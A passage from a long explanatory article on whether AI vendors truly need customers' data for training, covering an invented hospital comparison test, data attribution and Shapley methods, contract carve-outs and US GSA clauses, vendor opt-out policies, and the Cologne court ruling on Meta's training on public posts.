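A biased tester could easily sabotage an alternative by training it carelessly, so the vendor tunes the version with full access and an outside firm tunes the others, with the same computing budget for each version. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for comparing ways of choosing training data, and counts the computing used to discover a method as part of its budget. The hospitals also train each version three times and keep the one with the middle score on a practice set, because chance can decide a close comparison. When Singh compared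 two compression methods, changing only the random sample of text used to calibrate them reversed their ranking in five of eight comparisons.

The testers also record who could see the notes under each version. Staab and colleagues distinguish six points at which an attacker might reach the data, from collection to the finished model. Pooling the notes on the vendor's servers would expose them at several of these points, while a synthetic version written without the hospitals' notes would expose none of them during training.

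The test notes come from the three months after the archive ends, so no version has trained on them. They also show whether the tool works with new drugs, staff and templates. Transplant patients are only 4 percent of the total and have unusually complicated follow-up, so the hospitals collect a separate set of 400 notes about these patients, with a margin of 5 points.

### The results and the decision

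These results are invented. The interval is the range of plausible differences given the test notes, and an alternative passes if the whole interval is above −2.

| Version | Accuracy, all patients | Difference from full access, in points (90% interval) | Accuracy, transplant patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model alone | 83.0% | −8.0 (−9.3 to −6.7) | 70% |
| With retrieval | 86.5% | −4.5 (−5.7 to −3.3) | 75% |
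| Public and licensed notes | 87.4% | −3.6 (−4.8 to −2.4) | 76% |
| Synthetic notes | 89.6% | −1.4 (−2.5 to −0.3) | 77% |
| 20,000 real notes | 90.4% | −0.6 (−1.6 to 0.4) | 78% |
| Federated, all notes | 90.8% | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.6) | 87% |
| Full access, pooled | 91.0% | | 88% |

The vendor was right that retrieval and public notes are both clearly worse than full access, by more than the margin, so the hospitals can't reasonably tell it to use those instead.

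The interval for the synthetic notes includes both acceptable and unacceptable losses, so the hospitals' test doesn't settle whether the notes are good enough. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof, which the GDPR places on the company. A regulator could therefore require the vendor to pass a substantial-superiority test, which means showing that full access is better by *more* than 2 points. The vendor would fail that test here. A larger test might settle the question, but if synthetic notes really are 1.4 points worse, proving that they are within the margin would take about 15,500 notes, each marked by two doctors.

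The sample of 20,000 real notes passes for patients overall but fails for transplant patients, scoring 10 points below full access (−13.1 to −6.9) with only about 800 of their notes. This is the strongest evidence for the vendor's claim, because it shows that a small random sample would leave a vulnerable group with a much worse tool. European law partly recognises this problem. Shanmugam and colleagues point out that the GDPR requires data to be adequate as well as limited, which can mean collecting more data about a group that the existing data underrepresents.

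Federated training passes for both groups, so the hospitals have no reason to export the archive. The vendor then proposes federated training on the 20,000 notes plus all of the archive's 24,000 transplant notes, about 43,200 in total. Since the two sides chose this version after seeing the results, they test it on new notes from the following three months. It passes both tests, coming within 0.5 points of full access overall (lower limit −1.4) and within 1.5 points for transplant patients (lower limit −4.0). Testing on new notes also reduces the risk of accepting an alternative that passed by chance. If six alternatives were all just bad enough to fail, and each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing, the chance of at least one false pass would be about 26 percent, assuming independent errors.

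The hospitals approve that version. The vendor can train on real notes, including every transplant note, but it doesn't get the other 556,800 notes or a copy of any notes on its own servers. The approval covers the tool these hospitals use. The test didn't measure whether the notes would improve the tool for the vendor's other customers, so the vendor would have to show that separately. The hospitals should also explain to transplant patients that a much larger share of their notes is used than of anyone else's.

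### Estimating the value of data without retraining

Some researchers try to avoid training many versions of a model by estimating what each record contributed to an existing one, which is called data attribution. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution (2026)*, exact answers still require retraining, so researchers usually judge the estimates by how closely they match the results of retraining.

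Influence functions are the best-known shortcut. They estimate how much the error on a test case would rise if one of the n training records had been missing:

change in error ≈ (1/n) × g_test · H⁻¹ · g_record

Here g_record, the record's gradient, lists how the model's error on that record changes with each parameter, and g_test is the same list for the test case. H describes how sharply the training error curves around the finished model. A record gets a high score if adjusting the model to fit it would also have reduced the model's error on the test case.

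The estimates can be accurate in small experiments. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained the small language model GPT-2 on 512 short passages, then repeated the training 50 times with one passage missing each time. The best estimates ranked the passages in much the same order as retraining did, with a correlation of 0.845. The software can produce estimates for models with 110 billion parameters, but the paper checked it against retraining only up to 7 billion. Such checks take many training runs even for tiny models. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 runs to measure the effect of removing 50 examples, because it repeated each run 50 times to average out chance.

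A necessity claim is about a large group of records, though, and Matlin and colleagues warn that adding up individual scores doesn't give the group's effect. Suppose every fact in the archive appears in two notes. Removing either note changes nothing, so each gets a score near zero, but removing both loses the fact. They also describe Coalson and colleagues' experiment on a small model that had learned toxic language. Deleting the 10 percent of documents with the highest scores for toxicity reduced the model's toxicity by at most 10 percent. Deleting half of the documents reduced it by 33 percent but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary language. Scoring individual words worked far better.

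Matlin and colleagues also stress that a record's past contribution to a model does not establish its future value. Even if a vendor shows that last year's notes taught its model a great deal, this year's notes might add nothing because the model has already learned what they contain.

### Data Shapley

Data Shapley takes a different approach, borrowed from the theory of how to divide the winnings of a team fairly. It values each contributor by the improvement it brings when it joins the others, averaged over every order in which they could join. For contributor i among n,

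φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where the sum covers every group S of other contributors, V is the model's performance, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size.

Suppose a vendor can train a model on records from three hospitals. A and B have nearly identical patients, and training on records from either or both raises accuracy from 80% to 88%. C has different patients, and its records add 2 points whatever other records are used. The Shapley values are 4 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. They add up to the total gain of 10 points and would be a sensible way to split a payment among the hospitals. But A's value of 4 doesn't mean that its records are necessary, because the model would be just as accurate with only B's and C's. If the vendor could use records from only two hospitals, choosing the two with the highest values would mean using A and B, which give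 88%, while A and C would give 90%.

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain the problem in the same way in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* A single number can't show which kinds of cases a contributor helps with, so the sum of these numbers poorly predicts how a group of records will perform, and selecting records by them is sometimes no better than choosing at random. The paper's method calculates values separately for each test case, then combines them so that helping with an already covered case counts for less. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) points out that quite different situations can produce identical values.

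The exact calculation requires training a model for every possible group, which is feasible for four hospitals (16 models) but not for 30 customers (more than a billion). *Data Shapley in One Training Run (2024)* avoids the retraining by tracking each example's contribution while a single model trains. The result describes only that run and can't show how well the model would have done with other data instead.

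Influence scores and Shapley values are therefore most useful for deciding what to test. If the transplant notes score highly, the hospitals have a reason to train one version of the model with them and one without. Matlin and colleagues suggest a small trial before a larger run, for example changing the data only at the end of training.

### Audits that only query the finished model

*Auditing Black-Box Prediction Models for Data Minimization Compliance* (Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella, 2021) presents an audit for regulators who have no access to the training data. The auditor sends cases to the model, replaces one input with the same fixed value in every case, and counts how often the prediction changes. If a lender's model gives the same answer for 99.5 percent of applicants when everyone's marital status is set to "single", the model hardly needs that input. The model meets the data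 minimization standard at level β if fixing an input always changes at least a share β of the predictions, whichever input and value the auditor chooses. When queries are limited, the method directs them to the inputs that look least necessary.

The approach takes little effort and is hard for a vendor to refuse, but it can give wrong answers. *Tools for responsible decision-making in machine learning* (Rastegarpanah, 2021) considers inputs only one at a time. If a model uses both age and date of birth, each could look unnecessary because the other makes up for it. The approach would also count an input as necessary if it changes many predictions for the worse, because the auditor doesn't know the model's purpose or the right answers. *P2NIA* (2025) adds that an auditor who doesn't know what the platform's real users look like can get a biased result, and proposes that platform and auditor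 cooperate.

The audit's main limitation is that it covers the inputs a model uses to make a prediction, not the records that trained it. An auditor could blank out the medication section of a discharge note and find that the tool relies on it, but would not learn whether training needed 600,000 other patients' notes. An auditor who has test cases with known answers can still use queries to check the vendor's accuracy figures.

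### Who runs the test, and what to ask for

The vendor can run the test most cheaply because it has the engineers and the training software, but it has an interest in the result. The customer can reduce the risk of a biased result by withholding the test notes and their answers from the vendor and accepting only the versions that the plan lists.

An independent auditor is more credible but needs more access than auditors usually get. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back (2024)*, a discussion of access in AI auditing, treats the ability to query a model as the minimum and weighs further access against protecting proprietary technology and privacy. To test a necessity claim, the auditor must train a model with and without the data, or supervise someone who does.

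Running the test in a secure facility is often the best compromise. The vendor sends in its model and code, the data owner provides the records, and only the scores leave, after someone has checked them. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English patients' records, already works much like this for statistical studies. Researchers write their code using dummy data, and the platform runs it on the real records.

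Many customers can't afford any of this, but they can ask what the vendor has already done. The most useful documents are:

- the vendor's written assessment of why it needs the data, with its date
- the number of training records from each source, and the period they cover
- a list of every comparison the vendor ran, including failed and abandoned ones
- results for smaller amounts of data, so that the customer can see whether the gains were levelling off
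- the starting model, settings and computing budget for each version
- the source and dates of the test cases, and how the vendor kept them out of training
- results for each test case and each important group, not just averages
- the alternatives the vendor tried, and why it rejected them
- a list of who can see the records, where copies go and when the vendor deletes them

The list of all comparisons the vendor ran is probably the most revealing, because a vendor that ran 30 and reports the best one may be reporting a result that is due to luck. Results for each test case let a customer check the statistics. None of the 16 claims in Singh's audit came with per-case results for the tasks they relied on.

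### What vendors object to

Retraining a large model from scratch several times would cost far too much, and regulators should not demand it. But customers' records usually enter when a vendor fine-tunes an existing model, which is much cheaper. The hospital test needs 15 fine-tuning runs, three for each of the five trained versions. If the records go into pretraining, the vendor can test smaller models first. In the toxicity experiment that Matlin and colleagues describe, the words picked out with a 160-million-parameter model also worked for models with up to 1 billion parameters. But tests on a small model may overstate the value of specialist data, because a small model starts with less knowledge. The vendor should therefore test two sizes and report whether the gap shrinks in the larger model.

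Vendors can reasonably treat some results as trade secrets, such as which kinds of records improve a medical model most. But an auditor bound by confidentiality can see the full results and give the customer only the differences, their intervals and a verdict on each alternative. These don't reveal the model's parameters or its training method. If a vendor won't show the results to anyone, the customer can only take the claim on trust.

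Testing also needs sensitive data. The hospitals' first round used 2,400 test notes, and the versions trained on all the notes used the whole archive, although it stayed inside the hospitals. Under European law, the test itself uses personal data and so needs a legal ground. The hospitals could reduce the exposure by setting a target, such as 90 percent accuracy, and starting with the least intrusive version. If that version reached the target, nobody would have to train on the archive. But the hospitals would then never learn how much better a model with full access would have performed, and a vendor could fairly object if the target was low.

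The hardest objection to test is that gains may appear only at scale. Four hospitals can't find out what the records of 400 would do. The vendor may be right, and it can support its claim with results at two or three dataset sizes, using records from customers who have already agreed to share them, and a prediction for the next size that others can check. But if the gain requires 400 hospitals, leaving out these four would probably make little difference.

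## Contract terms that keep customer data out of training

Most customers will never run a test like the hospitals', but they don't have to disprove a vendor's necessity claim before refusing to let it train on their data. The usual way to refuse is a training carve-out, a contract term that bars the vendor from using a customer's data to train or improve its models. A carve-out can be one sentence long, but other parts of the contract can still allow that use.

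### How a broad right undoes a ban

Suppose a maker of milking machines buys an AI assistant for its support desk. The contract, which is invented, contains these terms:

> 1. "Customer Data" means files and records that Customer uploads to the Service. It does not include Usage Data or De-identified Data.
> 2. "Usage Data" means information generated through use of the Service, including queries, responses, ratings and corrections.
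> 3. Vendor will not use Customer Data to train artificial intelligence models.
> 4. Vendor may use Usage Data and De-identified Data to provide, maintain and improve its services.

A farmer writes that his machine's pump fails in below-freezing temperatures. The manufacturer uploads his ticket, which is Customer Data, so the vendor can't train on it as it stands. A support agent pastes the complaint into the assistant and asks it to draft a reply. The assistant attributes the failure to a blocked filter, and the agent corrects the draft to say that the pump has a faulty seal and the company will replace it for free.

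The question, the draft and the correction are all Usage Data, so term 4 lets the vendor use them to improve its services. The vendor can also remove the farmer's name from the ticket and use the rest as De-identified Data. Its shared model could then learn that this manufacturer's pumps have bad seals, and the vendor would have kept its promise in term 3.

National Law Review's *From “Service Improvement” to AI Exploitation* (2026) explains that customers for years accepted clauses letting vendors use their data to "improve" services, because they took this to cover debugging, security monitoring and performance tuning. A vendor may now rely on the same wording to train models or build new features.

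A safer contract defines the data widely and the permitted uses narrowly:

> 1. "Customer Data" means everything that Customer or its users submit to the Service, everything the Service produces in response, and anything derived from either, including logs, ratings, corrections and de-identified, aggregated or synthetic versions. It does not include counts and timings that reveal nothing about Customer's activities.
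> 2. Vendor may use Customer Data only to provide the Service to Customer. Vendor will not use it, or let anyone else use it, to train or improve any model, except a model that only Customer can use.
> 3. These terms survive the end of the contract and prevail over any other terms, including any that Vendor posts online.

### Usage data and derived data

In March 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the federal government's purchasing, circulated a draft contract clause with one of the broadest public definitions of a customer's data. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government ownership of its prompts and documents and of everything the AI system produced from them, including logs, metadata, and anonymised, derivative and synthetic data. Contractors kept technical data such as token counts and processing times,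 as long as it contained no government data or "government usage context".

The March draft didn't define that last phrase, but the final version does. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the phrase means information that exists because the government used AI and that reveals how the government works or supports a material inference about its non-public activities. Records that are harmless on their own can meet the definition together. A company has the same problem if its staff ask an assistant fifty questions about warehouse rents in Leeds. No single question is confidential, but anyone who saw all fifty could guess where the company plans to open its next depot.

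Vendors can fairly object to very wide definitions. A contract that banned every use of usage data for improvement would stop a vendor from noticing that its assistant crashes on long files. The exclusion for counts and timings solves most of this problem. For the rest, the contract can replace the word "improve" with the specific purposes the vendor needs, such as fixing faults and detecting attacks. National Law Review says that many vendors are willing to narrow their wording when a customer frames the issue clearly.

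### De-identified and aggregated data

Removing the farmer's name protects the farmer but not the manufacturer, whose secret is the faulty seal. Venable similarly warns that de-identified data can still contain confidential or valuable information, and suggests that contracts specify how a vendor must de-identify or aggregate it.

For aggregated data, the most useful requirement is a minimum number of customers. Suppose a vendor's product reports the average discount that equipment makers give to large farms, and only two makers use the product. If the average is 12 percent and one maker gives 8 percent, it can work out that the other gives 16 percent. With 200 makers in the average, it would learn almost nothing about any one of them. A contract could require data from at least 50 customers and cap each customer's share, since an average dominated by one customer reveals that customer's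 figures.

Even a well-designed average can put a customer at a disadvantage. According to National Law Review, many companies object to a vendor using their operational information to help other customers, whether or not anyone can trace it to them. For example, a manufacturer that spent years learning which repairs work may not want its competitors' AI assistants to suggest them.

### Private copies and feedback

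The exception for "a model that only Customer can use" allows a private fine-tuned copy. The March draft treated such copies as "Custom Developments", which the contractor had to reserve for the government's exclusive use and keep confidential. But one of the draft's prohibitions, read literally, barred fine-tuning any model on government data, even a private copy. A customer that wants a private copy should write the exception into the ban, as the example does.

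Venable warns that a vendor that trains a shared model on personal data may become a controller instead of a processor that only follows the customer's instructions. The customer might then have to update its privacy policy. Under some US state laws, the arrangement could also count as selling personal data, which would give people a right to opt out.

Feedback needs its own sentence in the contract because it often contains the data it comments on. A complaint that the export button is slow reveals nothing sensitive, but the support agent's correction about the faulty seal reveals a product defect and is the kind of example that vendors most want for training. Under the March draft, the government owned all its feedback, and contractors could not use feedback containing government data to improve their systems.

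### The vendor's suppliers

An AI assistant often runs on another company's model and a third company's servers, and the manufacturer's contract binds neither company. GSA tried three ways to cover them. The March draft made the contractor responsible for any company that provided, operated or licensed the AI system. In June, GSA proposed a revised clause that divided the supply chain into four roles, each with its own duties to pass down. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) notes that a contractor could instead collect written assurances from its suppliers, but would then depend heavily on those assurances being accurate.

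The final clause drops the four roles, and its duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for this over the summer, writing that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, had called the June duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. That objection was right about developers who only publish a model, because a company that never receives a prompt can't train on it. Private contracts should follow the same rule and bind every company that receives the data to the same ban.

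### What deletion can mean

Deleting a customer's files is straightforward. Removing what a model has learned from them is much harder, and the customer may want any of several things:

- The vendor deletes the records and keeps the model.
- The vendor deletes the records and leaves them out of later training runs.
- The vendor retrains the model from a version that had not yet seen the records.
- The vendor withdraws the model altogether.

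The first option leaves what the model learned from the customer's data in place, and so does the second until a new model replaces the old one. Only the third and fourth remove it, and a vendor with 10,000 customers can't retrain a large model every time one of them leaves. "Unlearning" methods take less computation than retraining and adjust a finished model to behave as though it had never seen certain records, but checking that nothing remains is difficult. A modular design like FlexOlmo's avoids the difficulty if the vendor planned for it from the start.

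Under the March draft, contractors had to delete all government data and custom models at the end of the contract, along with "all copies, backups and derivatives", and certify in writing that they had done so. The draft didn't define "derivatives". If a contractor had secretly trained its main commercial model on agency files, the government could have argued that the word covered that model too. The contractor would surely have disagreed, so a customer that wants the right to have such a model deleted should write that into the contract.

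Morgan Lewis lists rights that survive termination among the terms to check. A vendor that promises not to train "during the term" but keeps the records for another year could start training the day after the contract ends.

### Checking that the vendor complied

A customer can't see what data a vendor trained on, but it can plant an invented fact in its records, such as a part number that exists nowhere else, and later try to get the vendor's shared model to repeat it. Success would be strong evidence of a breach, but failure would prove very little, because models don't memorise everything they train on.

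Records of where the data went are more useful. The March draft required contractors to provide tools for keeping detailed records of all processing of government data, and to log and justify any human access. The June proposal added that contractors would not have to disclose source code, model parameters or trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. This limit would do little to hinder an audit of training, since an auditor would learn much more from a list of the datasets used in each run than from the model's parameters. A small customer could ask for a yearly written statement from one of the vendor's executives that its data was not used for training, which is easy to provide if it is true.

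### Terms that change after signing

A carve-out offers little protection if the vendor can rewrite it. National Law Review reports that vendors increasingly introduce AI-related changes through hyperlinked terms, privacy policies and feature notices, without negotiating an amendment. An order-of-precedence clause, like the third term in the safer contract, gives the signed agreement priority over those documents. Morgan Lewis suggests requiring the customer's affirmative opt-in before any training starts.

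In May 2024, users of Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, noticed that its privacy principles allowed it by default to analyse customers' messages and files to develop machine-learning models. To opt out, someone with authority over a customer's workspace had to email the company. Slack replied that it used the data for features such as search ranking and channel and emoji recommendations, not to train generative models, and it then rewrote the page to make this clearer.

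HubSpot, whose software stores companies' contacts and sales records, quickly withdrew a similar change in July 2026. According to National Law Review, it had tried to expand its use of customers' records to support a new AI lead-generation feature, and potentially to share some of the data across its platform.

The HubSpot plan shows why a clause that mentions only training is too narrow. A vendor can pass one customer's contact details to another without training any model, and a sales list loses value once rivals have it. A feature that finds new prospects needs contact data from somewhere, so a necessity claim would have been more plausible here than most. But one customer's gain would have come partly at another's expense. A clause that lets the vendor use data only to serve the customer who supplied it prevents the vendor from sharing the data with other customers or using it to train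 models for them.

Google's reversal involved individuals, who can't negotiate their terms. Earlier in 2026, it introduced a policy that let it train AI models on people's activity in Search, Maps, Shopping and other services unless they turned off their search history. On 30 November, it announced a setting that lets people keep their history and opt out of AI training. Bot Mutiny's *Google Adds Opt-Out of AI Training on Future Search Activity* (2026) recounts the announcement and TechCrunch's reporting on it. Consumer groups had criticised the old policy, and a law firm had announced an investigation in August, but Google gave no reason for the change.

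The old policy had tied search history to permission to train, though saving a list of someone's searches requires only storage. Google's decision amounts to a concession that the history feature never depended on that permission. It doesn't show whether search activity improves Google's models, and the company will presumably keep training on the activity of everyone who doesn't refuse.

The setting covers only future activity, and Google didn't explain what would happen to the activity it had already collected or say whether training would be on or off by default. The rollout will take months, so for now some people can refuse training only by giving up their history.

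### The US government's ban

The federal government, a much stronger negotiator, has chosen a near-total ban. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a White House budget office memorandum, Vought (2025) told agencies to ensure their contracts "permanently prohibit" vendors from using non-public agency data to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The ban covers both agencies' inputs to a system and its outputs. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that agencies renew after that date.

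The GSA clause turns this instruction into contract language. The table compares the memorandum with GSA's two drafts.

| | 2025 memorandum | March 2026 draft | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that agencies buy, except AI embedded in common commercial products | All AI that agencies buy through GSA contracts | Large language models that process government data, with exceptions for common products and incidental uses |
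| Data covered | Non-public inputs and outputs | Inputs and outputs, including logs, metadata and derived data | Inputs and outputs, but not the contractor's own earlier content |
| Training | No further training of publicly or commercially available AI | No training, fine-tuning or other improvement of any AI model | No training, fine-tuning or other improvement of a large language model |
| Other banned uses | Collecting or keeping data beyond what the contract reasonably needs | Marketing, sales, strategy and other business decisions | The same, plus selling or licensing the data and passing it to unauthorised parties |

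The June proposal has a narrower training ban that covers only large language models, so it wouldn't by itself stop a contractor from training a fraud detector or an image classifier on agency records. The separate ban on using data beyond the scope of the contract probably would, but a private customer copying the language should write "any model".

Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* criticised the June text for leaving "incidental" undefined. A contractor could have argued that the chatbot in its accounting software was incidental to the accounting.

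GSA issued the final clause at the end of September. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause applies wherever a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. The clause now covers document and productivity tools, and it overrides a contractor's conflicting click-through terms. Wiley lists no loosening of the ban on training among the changes since June.

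The final clause is a "class deviation", which lets an agency change its contracting rules before formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October 2026 and stays in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through rulemaking, which has no dates yet. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts. Zava's blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026) recommends that private buyers borrow the clause's structure without assuming they have GSA's bargaining power.

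Under the memorandum, vendors may collect and keep agency data only when "reasonably necessary to serve the intended purposes of the contract". As with Maryland's rule on sensitive data, necessity depends on the buyer's purpose, so a vendor would not gain a right to tax officials' prompts by proving that the prompts improve its commercial model. The memorandum also requires agencies to run independent evaluations on their own data and recommends keeping that data from the vendor, as the four hospitals did with their test notes.

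The ban has exceptions. An agency can consent to training, and the March draft let an agency and a contractor revise the data terms for a particular order. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems or the intelligence agencies, so it wouldn't block the Pentagon's plan to train models on classified records.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University whose suggestions resemble the new definition of usage context, acknowledges a tension between protecting sensitive information and avoiding rules that undermine a product's performance or deter vendors (quoted in Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The training ban probably does little harm to the government's own tools, because a contractor can still use the data to do the work the agency ordered. Other customers lose more, since the shared model can't learn from federal use. In its summary of its comments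 on the June proposal, PSC objected to the clause's scope, ownership terms and compliance burdens, but did not single out the training ban. That suggests that many contractors can do business without training on government data.

### Who gets a carve-out by default

Vendors' own policies divide customers in a similar way.

| Vendor | Individuals and smaller customers | Larger organisations |
|---|---|---|
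| GitHub (Copilot) | Trains on Free, Pro and Pro+ users' interactions unless they opt out | The March 2026 change doesn't apply to business customers |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Trains on consumers' chats if they allow it, and may use chats flagged for safety review even if they don't | The consumer policy excludes commercial, government and education services |
| Atlassian (Jira, Confluence) | Administrators can refuse to contribute in-app data but not metadata | Enterprise customers can refuse both |

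Apple is an exception among consumer companies because it trains on people's Siri requests only if they agree. *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, says that many AI tools collect usage data by default to try to improve the tools. The EFF accepts that language models tend to become more accurate and useful with more training data, but argues that people should always be able to opt out. Its case for a choice therefore doesn't depend on showing that the data is useless.

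The pattern in the table follows bargaining power more closely than sensitivity. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump in her breast has shared something more private than what most support tickets contain, but she has to find the setting to opt out of training, while a company's lawyers can insist on a contract term that excludes its data. The difference also has a legal reason, because companies often hold data that belongs to their clients and employees and may have no right to let a vendor train on it.

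### Do no-training plans disprove the claim?

Critics can cite these plans as evidence against vendors' necessity claims. If a company sells the same assistant to banks and promises never to train on their data, it can evidently provide the assistant to a customer without training on that customer's data. This refutes the strongest kind of necessity claim, that the product cannot work without training on the customer's own records.

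A bank's no-training plan shows that the vendor doesn't need that bank's data in particular, but not that the vendor could do without the whole pool of data. The bank's assistant may be good partly because other people's conversations improved it. Slack acknowledged this in 2024, when it told customers that those who opted out would still benefit from its globally trained models.

But the vendor's reply weakens the claim that only customers' records will do. If hobbyists' code improves a bank's coding assistant, then data from one group can improve a product for a very different group, and records from volunteers or paid testers might also work. GitHub reported gains from training on Microsoft employees' data before it asked the public for theirs. Training the model with and without the consumer data, then comparing the two versions on the bank's kind of work, would show whether that data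 helps the bank.

The price of a no-training plan is also weak evidence. Suppose two plans cost $20 and $25 a month and differ only in whether the vendor trains on the data. The vendor is willing to accept $5 a month instead of a user's data. If a million users chose the more expensive plan, the vendor would collect an extra $60 million a year, which would pay for many volunteers and licensed records. But business plans usually include security controls and support too, so the actual price difference doesn't measure the value of the data.

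Vendors get nothing in return for free opt-outs like GitHub's, but offering one is weak evidence that a vendor doesn't need customer data if few people use it. On the learning curve from the earlier worked example, with a pool of a million records, the error rises by about 0.02 points if 5 percent of users opt out and take their records with them. If the vendor had to ask first and only 10 percent agreed, it would rise by about 1.6 points.

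A vendor that offers an opt-out has shown that it can manage without data from people likely to opt out. To argue that it can't switch to asking permission first, it would need to know how many users would agree. Google, GitHub and Atlassian could each find out by asking a random sample of their users.

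## Disputes before courts and regulators

Vendors rarely have to defend a necessity claim before someone who can reject it. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had to in May 2025, when a German court considered whether it needed users' public posts to train its AI. Three other disputes, two in Britain and one in the United States, involved hospital records, children's voices and the medical histories of almost everyone in England. Their outcomes depended mostly on factors other than how much the data improved a model.

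### Meta in Cologne

In April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its models on what adults in the EU had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram, including photos and comments, and on "flywheel" data, meaning their exchanges with Meta's AI features. Users had about six weeks to object. Meta had planned to begin a year earlier but postponed the training after the Irish data protection authority (its lead EU regulator) and others raised concerns.

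The consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order against the use of the public posts, but not against the use of flywheel data. The court held a hearing on 22 May and refused the order the next day, four days before the training was due to start.

The court confirmed that Meta bore the burden of proving necessity. But in urgent proceedings, a German court only has to find a fact more likely than not, whereas at an ordinary trial it must be fully convinced. Meta therefore had to show, to this lower standard, that the posts would serve its purpose and that no less intrusive method would serve it equally well.

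Meta said the purpose of training on the posts was to create an assistant that could answer questions in chats, help plan a holiday, draft texts, and adapt to regional habits. The court had no doubt that the training could achieve this. That is plausible, since people discuss carnival clubs, recycling rules and local slang more freely on Facebook than on most websites. But the court only needed to decide whether the posts could help, not how much.

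The consumer group proposed using anonymised or synthetic data instead. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, reports that Meta made a credible case that it had examined alternatives such as synthetic data and found them not equally suitable. BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, a summary by another firm, says the court accepted Meta's argument that anonymised data would lead to an "inferior product".

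The court may well have been right about synthetic data, since a generator would probably have needed the real posts to learn local habits. Anonymisation is harder to judge. As the court noted, removing every clue to a person's identity from millions of casual comments is impractical, but Meta could have left out the most revealing posts, and nobody had to show how much that would have harmed the model.

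The group also proposed that Meta train only on flywheel data, meaning people's conversations with its AI assistant. The court accepted Meta's claim that this too would give an inferior product. Meta had good reason to say so, since it had released the assistant in the EU only in March 2025 and can't have had many European conversations to learn from. It is also doubtful that this option was less intrusive, because people may tell a chatbot things they would never put in a public Facebook post.

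Finally, the group argued that Meta had to show each data point was necessary, and that it could not have done so for such a large collection. The court replied that the EDPB accepts legitimate interest as a possible ground for AI training, so courts must not set requirements that no developer could meet. That is a sound answer to the argument as the group put it.

The court judged the posts as a single pool, which is too generous to Meta. Meta had told users that it would use everything they had shared publicly since they opened their accounts, which for some people means posts from the 2000s. The court could have asked whether a model trained only on recent posts would handle regional habits just as well. It could have defined recent posts as those made from 26 June 2024 onwards, because it found that users could reasonably expect AI training only for those posts. It used that date when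 it balanced Meta's interests against users' rights, but not when it considered how much data Meta needed.

The judges also considered an alternative from the legal literature, that Meta could have collected text from the open web, as its rivals do. They rejected this because it would intrude further on people's rights, since website authors would not have Meta's safeguards or its objection form. They also said it would not provide the "regional" data Meta wanted. The second reason is much weaker than the first, because the open web includes German local newspapers, club pages and forums.

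On data minimisation, the court gave Meta credit for its efforts to make people harder to identify. heise online's *Cologne ruling* lists the details covered, including full names, email addresses, phone numbers, bank details and number plates. Meta did not obscure faces in photographs, and nobody disputed that the data was still not anonymised. The Hamburg data protection commissioner, who is responsible for Meta's office in Germany, told the court that he accepted in principle that the training was necessary. He had doubts only about particularly intrusive details such as card numbers, which Meta's measures addressed.

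When it weighed the interests, the court went further than finding that the alternatives were worse. It thought it at least more likely than not that Meta absolutely depended on the posts to adapt its AI to regional habits. Rival assistants already handled German, and much of German life, without access to Facebook's archive. The evidence supported a finding that Meta's assistant would be less well adapted without the posts, but hardly that adapting it would be impossible.

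The court also acknowledged serious drawbacks for users, including that Meta could remove data from a trained model only to a limited extent and that people who appeared in someone else's posts had no effective way to object. It still found that users' interests did not outweigh Meta's, mainly because the posts were already public, the risk to individuals was low, and users could withdraw their own posts.

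### Did anyone know that the posts would help?

The most detailed criticism of the ruling is *AI hot mess*, by Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. It relies partly on accounts from two people who attended the hearing, one of them involved on the consumer group's side. Pesch writes that the court based its decision on statements by a Meta product director. The judgment describes them as affirmations in lieu of an oath, in which false statements are a crime in Germany, but her sources say they were informal. She does not suggest that he said anything false, but she argues that the court should have asked for formal statements or explained why informal ones from an interested company were enough.

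Her remark about the value of the data is the most damaging to a necessity claim. She writes that "likely no one, not even Meta, knows" whether training on social media data will substantially improve the performance of Llama, Meta's family of models, and affect the market. She is discussing the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services, but the point also applies to necessity under the GDPR. If Meta didn't know whether the posts would improve its model, it could only predict that they were necessary.

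The court could answer that every decision made before training starts depends on a prediction. The legal test is whether the data is suitable for the purpose, and a company can't be expected to show results from training it hasn't yet been allowed to do. Pesch's remark also sets a higher standard than the court had to, because it refers to a substantial improvement that changes the market. Meta needed to show only that its assistant would more likely than not understand a joke about Düsseldorf, which is a much smaller improvement. The regulator who spoke at the hearing had not disputed the principle either.

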